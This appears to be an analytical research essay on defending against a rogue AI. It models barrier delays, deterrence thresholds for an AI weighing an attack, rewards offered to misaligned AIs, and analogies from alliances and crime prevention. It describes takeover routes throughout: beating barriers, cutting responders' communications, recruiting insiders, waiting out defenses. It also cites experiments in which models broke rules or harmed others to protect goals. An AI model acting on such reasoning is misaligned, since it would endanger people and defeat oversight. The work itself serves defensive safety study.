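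Making shutdowns less harmful could also make people too quick to order them. A rogue AI could fake an emergency, and a government could use an emergency as an excuse to silence its opponents. These risks seem acceptable for a brief network shutdown in a well-prepared country. Cutting the power would still kill many people even there, so it should remain difficult to order.

### How long a barrier has to hold

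Security engineers already use barriers to delay intruders until guards arrive, since a fence won't keep a determined intruder out forever. In an example from *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military design standard, an intruder takes 8 to 10 seconds to climb a fence, one to two minutes to break through an outside door, window or wall, and two to four minutes to get through a hardened inside door. Crossing open ground and doing three minutes of work inside bring the total to 8 minutes and 39 seconds.

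Only the delay after detection helps the guards, so *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook, counts delay from the moment a sensor first detects the intruder. The guards have more than eight minutes if a sensor on the fence raises the alarm, but only three if the motion sensor in the last room is the only one that works, however good the fence is. *PPS Design* (2025), National Nuclear Security Administration training slides on protecting research reactors, still includes "delay after detection" among its principles. Another is balanced delay, which means that no route should be much quicker than the others.

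If *D* is the total time the attacker needs, *t* is the time at which someone detects the attack, and *R* is the time the response takes, the defense holds when

*D* − *t* > *R*

Suppose the barriers delay an attacker for 40 minutes, a sensor detects the attack at minute 15, and the response takes 20 minutes. The responders arrive at minute 35, with five minutes to spare. If a more capable attacker cuts the total delay to 20 minutes, it will finish 15 minutes before they arrive. Moving faster might also make it set off the sensor sooner, at seven and a half minutes, but the responders would still be seven and a half minutes late. An attacker that gets through every stage just over 25% faster would beat this defense, so protection can fail suddenly even when the delay shrinks gradually.

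The same rule applies when the responder is an AI enforcer, and barriers can give it time to find and reach the attacker. Preparing for a shutdown can also shorten the response, because leaders can decide sooner if they need to be only 2% sure rather than 20%. A capable attacker will try to get through the barriers faster, stay hidden longer, and cut the responders' communications.

Some delays are hard to shorten, however clever the attacker is. Poison takes hours to spread through a city's water pipes, whoever controls the pumps, while a stolen file can be copied in seconds. People may therefore have time to protect a reservoir themselves, but they would probably need an AI to protect a server.

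## When a threat deters an AI

An AI may decide not to attack if it expects to fail or to be punished for trying. If it is deterred, defenders don't have to respond in time to stop an attack.

### What a threat needs

The economist Thomas Schelling saw deterrence as a combination of threats and assurances. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarizes his view that deterrence requires a clear and believable threat of harm to the adversary, who must also trust that it won't be punished if it complies.

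To meet the capability condition, an enforcer must be able to impose a penalty on the AI. An AI can't go to prison, but *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists some substitutes: penalizing the AI in training, restricting what it can do, or excluding it from the network where it deals with other agents. These would work on an AI with a job in a company, but would do little to one running on stolen servers, because an enforcer would first have to find and reach it.

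A threat is also credible only if the AI believes the enforcer would carry it out. A government might hesitate to cut the power to a city's data centers, and the AI could count on that. The threat is more believable if the enforcer acts automatically. But Lonergan, who writes about military AI, warns that autonomy and speed can undermine assurance, because people may be unable to call off a punishment once it begins.

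To communicate a threat, the deterrer needs a red line, an act that triggers the punishment. *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's critique of a plan for deterrence between states racing to build AI, says that the adversary must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and that the deterrer must be able to see it cross. "Don't copy yourself to an outside server" comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, but "Don't seize power" doesn't, because an AI could gain power through many small purchases, none of which seems to justify a response.

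Assurance, the promise that good behavior will not be punished, is easy to neglect. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute tokens to a common pool and, in one version, can pay to punish one another. Allowing punishment raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens but lowered those of AI agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The AI agents that contributed more drew more punishment, so good behavior did not protect them.

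### When an attack is worth the risk

Carlsmith treats going rogue as a choice between the AI's best rogue option and its best non-rogue option. He compares it to an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million and living on the run. He says her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her job (satisfaction), how much she wants the money on those terms (ambition), how much she minds lying and stealing (inhibition), and how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion).

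Leaving inhibition aside, the choice reduces to a simple rule. Let a successful attack be worth 1 to the AI, deletion 0, and continued good behavior *S*. A failed attack ends in deletion, and with probability *c* the enforcer also carries out a penalty of size *P*, so failure is worth −*cP* on average. If the attack succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*cP*. This is more than *S* when

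*p* > (*S* + *cP*) / (1 + *cP*)

The right-hand side is the bar that the AI's chance of success has to clear. The table shows the bar when *P* is 1.

| Chance that the penalty follows a failure | Bar if good behavior is worth 0.05 | Bar if it is worth 0.4 | Bar if it is worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 53% | 70% | 85% |
| 10% | 14% | 45% | 73% |
| None | 5% | 40% | 70% |

Barriers lower the AI's chance of success, and enforcers raise the chance it needs for an attack to be worthwhile. Suppose good behavior is worth 0.4 to the AI and an attack has a 60% chance of succeeding. The AI will hold back if punishment is certain but attack if the chance of punishment is only 10%. Barriers that cut its chance of success to 42% would deter it even when the chance of punishment is 10%.

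An outmatched enforcer therefore fails to deter attacks as well as to stop them. Even the 40% bar assumes that the AI is deleted if it fails. If the AI could escape after a failed attack and keep half the value it would have gained from behaving well, the bar would fall to 25%. If the AI would lose nothing by failing, any chance of success would make an attack worthwhile.

No penalty can raise the bar to 100% while *S* is below 1, so an AI that is certain to win will attack. Carlsmith makes the same point about an AI that could easily take over in many ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure, and its inhibitions matter less because it can probably find a way to take over that it doesn't mind using.

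Under the rule, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment, although research on human offenders suggests that the chance matters more. Raising the penalty may also lower the chance of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that may give persuasive wrong answers and an auditor for whom checking takes effort. Stronger penalties deter the AI from giving such answers, but they also weaken the auditor's incentive to check. If doubling *P* leads the enforcer to check half as often, the bar stays the same.

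### Penalties in experiments

Some current models appear to weigh penalties against gains. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions didn't mention a fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the regulation. When they said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34% of the time. When they said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it again obeyed every time.

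The rule explains the recovery but not the drop, because adding a small penalty should never make an attack more attractive. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a study of daycare centers, where parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. A weak threat may therefore work worse than a plain prohibition. Some other models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, kept obeying despite the small fine.

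Examples of enforcement had a large effect on some models. When the regulation was worded less strictly and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed 8% of the time without an example of another company being fined and 92% of the time with one. In all these tests the company would have paid the fine, so the results show how models weigh costs to an employer, not that they fear anything for themselves.

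In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) penalized AI agents directly. Ten agents running on a Grok model lived in a simulated town where they could punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In one version, software blocked every such act, and there were no crimes. In others, agents could report a crime, and the offender was sanctioned if the report was proven.

One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the experiment where reporting was easiest. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor was instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict. The other nine agents may have been easier to deter. In an earlier experiment, they committed 39 crimes over five runs without enforcement, 18 when proof depended on witnesses,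 and 9 when a signed record proved every valid report. This evidence is weak because the runs varied a lot and victims reported few crimes. The researchers also helped design the record system they were testing.

Anchor also made 36 of the 37 attempts that the software refused in that earlier experiment. The barrier stopped it without deterring it.

An AI may also hold back because it dislikes doing harm. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, made one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, choose between giving up a goal and causing harm. The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm together explained more than half the variation in its preferences. This resembles the inhibition in Carlsmith's account, where such an inhibition would make success worth less than 1. But when the model acted in longer simulated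 tasks, its low rate of harmful actions came mostly from runs in which it never reached a decision. An AI that hasn't attacked may not have noticed that it could, so its good behavior is poor evidence that a threat is working.

### AIs that are hard to deter

An AI that expects people to replace it has little to lose. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris argue that a misaligned AI too weak to take over should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. If good behavior is worth only 0.05 to such an AI and the chance of punishment is 10%, a 14% chance of success is enough to make attacking worthwhile.

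Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models how the risk of shutdown changes the value of good behavior. An AI earns one unit of reward at each step and values each later step 1% less than the one before. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 units. Taking over would remove that risk and be worth 99 units, minus any losses from the takeover itself. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so his AI attacks unless those losses would be very large. For an AI that might fail, the same figures make *S* about 0.51. If the chance of shutdown rose to 10% per step, *S* would fall to about 0.09. Shutting down well-behaved AIs more readily therefore makes the remaining ones harder to deter, unless people can assure them of something after shutdown, such as keeping their files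 and running them again.

The threat of deletion is weaker against an AI whose copies share its goal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) points out that each copy of an AI might care only about resources for itself, or equally about resources for all the copies. A copy that cares only about itself would lose everything it values if it were deleted. But suppose 1,000 copies share one goal and each contributes equally to it. If one attacks, fails and is deleted, the group loses a thousandth of the value of good behavior. With *S* at 0.4 and no further penalty, the attack is worth trying at a 0.07% chance of success. To deter it, the enforcer would have to threaten all the copies, including those that had behaved well, and this would weaken the assurance that good behavior is safe.

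Most goals give an AI a reason to stay running, but an AI that has almost finished its task, or expects another AI to finish it, could accept deletion. People might threaten its goal instead, for instance by promising to undo whatever it achieved. That would be hard if the AI hid its goal, because they would have to know what to threaten. Barriers can deter an AI even when people don't know its goal, since almost any AI that attacks for a purpose cares about its chance of success.

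Finally, an AI may misjudge its chances of success. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier piece by Carlsmith, assumes that the AI's estimate is reasonably accurate. An overconfident AI may attack despite strong defenses. The barriers will probably still stop it, but the threat will have failed to deter it.

When there are many AIs, whether any of them attacks depends most on the most overconfident one. Suppose 50 independent AIs each have a 30% chance of success, and their estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If an AI attacks when its estimate exceeds 45%, the chance that at least one attacks is about 96%. If the threshold is 70%, the chance is less than 0.2%. A reliable enforcer would therefore provide a margin for error that an outmatched one can't. An AI's mistakes can also help people. Forethought notes that an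 AI may suspect that a tempting opportunity is a test, which would make it less confident.

### Threats worse than deletion

The rule sets the value of deletion at 0, so imposing any penalty *P* means doing something to the AI that it considers worse than deletion. Carlsmith's objections to punishing AIs apply to threats of such penalties. He uses "threat" to mean something people would do mainly because the AI doesn't want it, so deleting a dangerous AI to stop it doesn't count.

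His moral objection is that AIs may be beings whose interests matter. People would create them, control them, and then threaten them, possibly without giving them a fair way to refuse to take part. He thinks punishments would at least have to meet the standards people apply to one another, such as being proportionate and humane, even if crueler punishments deterred better.

The practical objection to threats is that they sometimes have to be carried out. Powerful agents would then be trying to make things worse for each other, with no other benefit at the time. Carlsmith considers this kind of conflict basically the worst way the future could go wrong, and he doesn't want people to start it. An AI that learned from people to make threats might later be able to threaten them.

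Giving up such penalties would weaken deterrence much more for a strong enforcer than for a weak one. With *S* at 0.4, the bar would fall from 70% to 40% for an enforcer that always punishes, but only from 45% to 40% for one that punishes a tenth of the time. Extreme threats would therefore add little deterrence against a more capable attacker, while still carrying most of their dangers.

### Rewarding good behavior

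People can also raise the bar by making good behavior worth more. If *S* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the bar is 70% without any punishment, the same level that certain punishment produced when *S* was 0.4. An AI that attacks and fails loses the reward, but Carlsmith is more comfortable with withholding a reward than with punishment. He compares it to refusing to pay a plumber who tried to steal from you, rather than hurting him.

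It may be hard to know what an AI wants, so Carlsmith suggests offering rewards that are useful for many goals, such as computing power or some control over what happens to future copies. The reward has to improve the non-rogue option more than the rogue one, so people could make it conditional on cooperation they can verify. For example, an AI that reveals it has been deliberately underperforming can prove it by doing the task properly.

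The price depends heavily on the AI's attitude to risk. Forethought imagines an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, people would have to offer more than half the universe. But suppose the value it gets from *w* dollars is

1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. Then even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay, an offer of about $394 is enough. Spread over time, this comes to roughly 10 cents a day. Forethought wants companies to train AIs to have preferences like this, so that a misaligned one would still accept a small, safe payment. It only sketches how they might do so, and the plan depends on the preference surviving in an AI whose other goals have gone wrong.

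The AI also has to believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people control much of what an AI remembers and perceives, so it can't easily check their promises. Some promises may also have been false. As Carlsmith understands it, Anthropic offered in one experiment to deploy a model as thanks for revealing its true goal, and didn't follow through. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that people can complete soon and the AI can verify, so that the AI has to take less on trust.

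Rewards have the same limit as threats, because a superintelligence that could easily take over could also take the reward. According to Forethought, a deal requires the AI to think it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about rewarding weaker AIs, which could then help people prepare for stronger ones.

### Showing a defense without giving it away

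A barrier deters an AI only if the AI knows about it, and showing how strong the barrier is may reveal how to get around it. For example, publishing which germs a sensor network can detect might discourage an attacker that had planned to use one of them, but a better-informed attacker would learn which germs to avoid.

Suppose an AI will attack only if it thinks it has at least a 45% chance of success. It believes its chance against a barrier is 50%, but its real chance is 30%. Convincing evidence of the barrier's strength would lower its estimate to 30% and prevent the attack. But if the evidence also exposed a gap that raised the real chance to 50%, the AI would still attack and would be more likely to succeed. A more capable AI is more likely to find such a gap in whatever people publish.

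Defenders can safely reveal barriers that don't depend on secrecy. Cryptographers have long designed ciphers to stay secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. Similarly, a developer can publish the proof that a program has no memory errors without helping anyone cause one. Defenders can also reveal how many sensors they have without saying where the sensors are, which is how the hidden car trackers deterred thieves. They might also publish how often trusted testers defeated a defense and keep the methods secret, but an AI could reasonably doubt that the testers were as capable as it is.

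Bluffing is risky for the same reason. Overstating a weak barrier's strength might deter an AI that believed the claim, but a capable AI may be able to test the barrier quietly or work out the truth from public records. If it catches people lying about their defenses, it will also have less reason to believe their promises of reward.

Even a barrier that is safe to display may lead an attacker to try another method. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union responded to work on missile defense by developing decoys and missiles that carried several warheads. An AI that learns that every building has excellent air filters may give up on airborne germs and consider attacking the water supply. Deterring one kind of attack therefore makes people safer only if the alternatives are less likely to succeed or would do less harm.

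## What alliances and crime prevention show

Nobody has yet had to choose between barriers and AI enforcers as protection against a powerful rogue AI. But weaker countries have long had to decide how much to rely on strong allies rather than their own defenses, and car owners depend on both police and locks. Researchers have measured how well some of these protections worked.

### How often allies keep their promises

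Relying on an ally is roughly like relying on an AI enforcer, because in both cases the protector still has to act when the attack comes. Two of the first statistical studies of alliances, from the 1980s, checked whether countries joined their allies' wars, and found that they did so in only 27% and 23% of the cases in which war tested the alliance. But many treaties promise only to consult or stay neutral, so a country could keep its promise and still be counted as breaking it.

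*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared what each country did in a war with what its treaty said, counting only promises that the war had triggered. It found that allies kept their promises 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the method to 2003 and found a rate of only 50%. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, tries to explain why that rate was so low. The newest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is between 50% and 74.5%.

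| Study | Period | Promises counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Defense, offense and nonaggression | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | All types | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defense only | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defense only | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | All alliances invoked by war | About two-thirds |

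Most of the gap comes from the years after 1945. The percentages for defense pacts correspond to 42 of 102 cases overall and 6 of 43 since 1945, so the figure for earlier cases is 36 of 59, or 61%. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, especially among alliances with many members, but they attribute it to a small number of closely related cases.

Some of the later failures depend on what counts as help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data count a country as having joined a war only if it lost at least 100 people in battle or contributed at least 1,000 troops. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States sent warships to escort Taiwan's supply vessels and gave its air force new missiles. The shelling subsided and Taiwan kept the islands, but the data still list this case as a broken promise. The data also leave out attacks by groups that aren't states,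 such as those of September 11, 2001, the only attacks for which NATO has invoked its promise of mutual defense.

Wartime records may also understate how reliable alliances are, because a reliable alliance may prevent the war that would test it. Only 19% of the defense alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested, compared with 53% before 1945. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are sound and the rest are weak, and attackers can partly tell which are which. If they attack 5% of the sound alliances and 40% of the weak ones, war tests four sound alliances and eight weak ones. Allies would then keep their word in only a third of the tested cases, even though 80% of all the alliances were sound. Storm is therefore probably right that the strongest alliances are more reliable than the averages suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

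*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that countries were more likely to break their alliance promises if their power had changed since they signed, if they were major powers, or if they weren't democracies. An AI enforcer whose abilities grow every few months would resemble a country whose power has changed, and perhaps a major power. But governments often abandon allies because war would kill their own citizens, and an AI doesn't have that reason.

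Allies also decide separately. If a country has three allies and each has a two-thirds chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 96%. Three copies of the same AI would probably either all help or all fail to help, so the chance of getting any help would stay close to two-thirds.

A protector's clients can also fight each other. When Honduras and El Salvador went to war in 1969, the United States had promised to defend both. An enforcer that protects two companies could face the same problem if their AIs attacked each other.

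### Whether alliances prevent attacks

An ally may deter an attack without ever having to fight. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* treats an alliance as information about who would join a fight, and finds that a country is less likely to become a target if its allies have promised to defend it. The type of promise matters, because a potential attacker learns something different from a treaty in which other countries promise to stay out.

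Preparation also seems to matter. Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study of alliances and militarized disputes (anything from a threat of force to a war) from 1816 to 2000. Countries whose alliances required close military coordination in peacetime were 23% less likely to become targets of such a dispute than countries whose alliances required little. The study also found that the protector's military strength matters more when two allies disagree about foreign policy.

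These results are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Countries seek allies when they feel threatened, which can make alliances look useless or harmful. Countries that train together may also differ from others in ways that keep them safe. Political scientists still disagree about whether alliances deter attacks in general. The 23% figure comes from comparing two kinds of alliance, so it doesn't show how a country would fare with no ally.

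If the result does carry over, an enforcer would deter more attacks if it had already rehearsed with the power companies and data centers it would need in a crisis. But an alliance usually adds strength as well as commitment. An attacker that might have beaten one country may not be able to beat two. A badly outmatched enforcer can be fully committed and still not change the attacker's chances much.

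### Ukraine's promises and its power grid

Ukraine first relied on other countries' promises, and later also on its own defenses. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to send troops. The main help the three countries promised was to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

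Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. By the standard Leeds and colleagues used, Russia broke its promise, while the United States and Britain kept theirs, because they had never promised to fight. After the 2022 invasion, both did far more than the memorandum required, sending weapons, money and intelligence. But in March 2025, during a dispute over peace talks, the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week. The memorandum's text was a poor guide to how much help Ukraine would get or how long it would last. Keeping the nuclear weapons might not have protected Ukraine either, because Moscow controlled the launch codes.

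Ukraine's power grid is the better test of hardening. In October 2022 Russia began firing large numbers of missiles and drones at it. Ukraine had the advantages of experienced repair crews, far more Soviet-built generating capacity than it needed, and a connection to continental Europe's grid that engineers had made in March 2022. Workers later put sandbags, and then concrete shelters, around important transformers. The shelters could stop fragments and many drones, but not a direct hit from a large missile.

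On November 23, 2022, a Russian attack blacked out most of Ukraine and disconnected every nuclear power station. Engineers reconnected the three stations still under Ukrainian control within about two days, but the damage accumulated. According to the International Energy Agency, Russia occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity in 2022 and 2023, and damaged about half of the large substations. Attacks in the spring of 2024 knocked out about 9 gigawatts more, and that summer many people had no electricity for much of the day. The agency warned that supply the following winter could fall short by as much as 6 gigawatts, about a third of peak demand. In January 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the system was meeting about 60% of the country's needs. One attack that month left about half of Kyiv's apartment buildings without heat in freezing weather.

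For more than three years, Ukraine's protection against a much larger attacker weakened but did not collapse. People suffered badly, but hospitals, trains and waterworks mostly kept running. However, hardening did nothing to stop Russian troops from occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear station, which had supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity.

It's hard to know how much of this to credit to the hardening, because Ukraine also had outside help. Foreign air defense systems shot down many of the missiles, and Ukraine couldn't make the interceptors for the best of those systems. Neighboring countries sold it electricity, and donors sent transformers, generators and the parts of a dismantled Lithuanian power station. If these protectors had stopped helping, the grid would probably have lost capacity much faster. Their help would also have done much less good without crews who could repair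 the damage between attacks.

A rogue AI might not have Russia's limits either. Russia had to build or buy each missile, and it would have risked a wider war by attacking the foreign factories that made the spare parts. An AI that attacked through software could hit the grid, the repair crews' communications and the factories on the same day.

### Catching thieves and stopping cars

Police officers resemble AI enforcers, and locks resemble hardened defenses. The best-known conclusion about police and punishment comes from Nagin's *Deterrence*, a chapter that restates his influential 2013 review. Nagin finds that the certainty of arrest deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment.

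He relies most on five studies. In a randomized trial, the threat of a short but almost certain jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. California's "three strikes" law threatens at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offense, and arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one. The other three studies found no clear effect. One looked at longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, and another at young people in Florida who turned 18 and so faced adult courts. In the last, a survey across the United States, young men thought their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached legal adulthood, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

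The number of police on the street makes a clearer difference. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, street robberies rose sharply, although fraud changed less. In Minneapolis, researchers roughly doubled police patrols at randomly chosen high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13%.

Nagin distinguishes between the police's role in catching offenders after a crime and their role as sentinels, whose presence discourages crime. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from their role as sentinels, since there is little evidence that faster responses or better investigations lead to more arrests. For example, a thief who sees an officer next to a car doesn't try to steal it.

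For AI enforcers, this suggests that watching the places an attacker needs, such as data centers and DNA suppliers, would deter more attacks than threatening worse penalties. But Nagin suggests that certainty may matter so much because people can lose their jobs, friends and reputations after an arrest, whatever the court decides, and an AI on stolen servers has none of these to lose. Under the earlier rule for when an AI attacks, likelier and harsher punishments deter equally well, and the research on humans doesn't show that an AI would treat them differently.

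The strongest evidence about barriers comes from engine immobilizers, which prevent thieves from hot-wiring a car by keeping the engine from starting without the right key. The European Union made them compulsory in new cars from October 1998. Because the rule depended on when a car was made and not on how likely it was to be stolen, economists could treat it as a natural experiment. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, followed thefts of 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. They compared cars built before and after the device became standard, adjusting for each car's model and age and for the calendar year.

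An earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* (2016) reports that thefts were 72% lower for cars with an immobiliser and 26% higher for older cars without one, a net fall of 46%, though the 26% figure is imprecise. These figures are changes in the logarithm of the theft rate, which exaggerate large falls. In ordinary percentages, thefts fell by about 51% for protected cars and rose by about 30% for older cars, a net fall of about 37%. The published 2016 version puts the net fall at 40%. It estimates that fitting 34 cars at €50 each prevents one theft, a cost of €1,700 per theft prevented.

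The device worked much better against amateurs. By the same conversion, it cut thefts of the cheapest two classes of car by about half. Thefts of executive cars, which attract professionals, fell only about 15%, too small a change to distinguish from no effect. For the first few years, a good immobilizer was nearly impossible to beat, so thieves stole keys or carried cars away on trucks. After about ten years, some learned to reprogram the car's electronics and start it without the key, a trick of the kind an AI might find in days.

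Immobilizers therefore look much better than longer sentences for preventing car theft. But *Crime place policy and politics* (2024), an overview of 17 systematic reviews of crime prevention in particular places, found that strategies involving police generally had larger effects than physical changes such as better lighting, greener streets or locks. So the success of immobilizers doesn't show that barriers usually work better than police. The overview describes the typical effect of all these strategies as modest to moderate.

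### Where blocked offenders go

The older Dutch cars are an example of displacement, which happens when offenders who can't commit one crime commit another instead. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder. The evaluations had checked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of those checks. They found the opposite in 27%, where crime also fell among unprotected targets, perhaps because offenders didn't know how far the protection went.

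The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of blocked offenders who moved elsewhere. In 13 studies with enough data for a comparison, fewer crimes moved to nearby areas, on average, than were prevented.

*The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports how often checks for each kind of displacement found it. Offenders switched to a different time in 36% of checks, a different target in 33%, a different kind of crime in 26%, a different place in 23% and a different method in 22%. The figure for time is based on only 31 checks.

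Later reviews mostly agree. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* examined 43 studies of measures covering larger areas, which offenders would have to travel farther to avoid, and found that displacement was uncommon. The 2024 overview also found no substantial displacement to nearby areas.

But some displacement is easy to miss. A burglar who takes up internet fraud may not appear in any local crime figures. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by the British security research center CREST, describes a study in which vehicle theft, robbery and bicycle theft all increased after people installed anti-burglary devices. After Rotterdam's port tightened its security, cocaine smugglers recruited port employees to lend them access cards or get them past the checks. A rogue AI could also recruit employees when a system's software is too secure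 to attack.

### Why an AI might switch more readily

Most criminals don't switch to other targets or crimes when security improves, largely for human reasons. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists motivation, familiarity and opportunity as the main influences on whether they switch. A casual shoplifter won't travel across town just because his local supermarket has improved its security. A car thief knows certain streets and certain models, and he learned his methods from friends. He would have to learn a new trade to commit bank fraud, and he needs money sooner than that.

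A general AI might know many fields, from chemistry to computer security. It could also compare thousands of options, whereas a burglar knows of only a few. Such an AI is less like the casual thief than like the career criminals and people seeking money whom the Center considers most likely to switch. An AI trying to take control would pursue that goal by any route that worked, so blocking one route wouldn't remove its reason to act.

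A rogue AI would also benefit from waiting, which was the most common form of displacement in the reviews even though human offenders grow old and need an income. The AI's stored copies could wait years for an organization to stop maintaining its defenses.

If an AI found a new method, all its copies could have it within minutes. Methods can spread quickly even among people. Many Hyundai and Kia cars sold in the United States had no immobilizer, and around 2021 thieves began posting videos that showed how to start them with a USB plug. Insurance claims for stolen Hyundais and Kias rose roughly tenfold between early 2020 and early 2023.

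A short calculation shows how much switching could matter. If a barrier stops a share *b* of attacks, a share *d* of those move elsewhere, and each does *h* times as much harm as the attack it replaced, the fraction of the original harm that remains is

1 − *b* × (1 − *d* × *h*)

Suppose a barrier stops 80% of attacks. If a quarter of the blocked attackers find an equally harmful alternative, 40% of the harm remains. If they all do, the barrier achieves nothing. If they all switch but the alternatives do only half as much harm, 60% remains. Studies of thieves therefore can't justify assuming that *d* will be small for an AI.

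Switching would still slow an AI down. Even highly motivated criminals need time to scout new places and learn new methods, which reduces crime in the meantime. An AI could learn a method almost immediately, but it might have to order different materials, gain access to different buildings or recruit different people. Each of these steps takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

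## How each defense fails as the attacker gets stronger

A rogue AI that can switch methods will look for the defense it most outmatches. It may be more skilled than the protector, and find a flaw or design a germ that the protector wouldn't have thought of. It may be faster, and finish before any response arrives. It may have more chips, money and robots, or run more copies of itself. Attackers can also surprise defenders, because they choose the time and place. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of the Normandy landings in 1944, when the Allies spread false information about where they would land, which forced the German military to divide its troops among more possible landing sites.

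These advantages help more against some defenses than others. An air filter works equally well regardless of the attacker's speed or number of copies. An enforcer can lose because of any of these advantages, although it may make up for one weakness with a strength elsewhere.

### How large the gap might be

Nobody can measure the capability gap between a future rogue AI and the AIs that would oppose it. A rough present-day comparison is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer.

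*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The comparison covers only publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the rogue AI were one of those unreleased models, the gap would be larger.

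Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, roughly matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, though some of the scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag of slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap depended on the task. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so the test measured skill at attacking but not whether the attack would succeed against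 a defense.

The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones.

A hospital defending itself with open-weight models against an escaped frontier model might therefore be about half a year behind. If the rogue AI ran on open weights, the leading laboratories would be ahead of it instead. AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. But having the better model isn't enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

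In biology, having the more capable AI might help a defender even less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed.

### The enforcer as a contestant

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, which turn each side's strength into an expected result. In one common version, the enforcer's chance of winning is

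*D*^*m* / (*A*^*m* + *D*^*m*)

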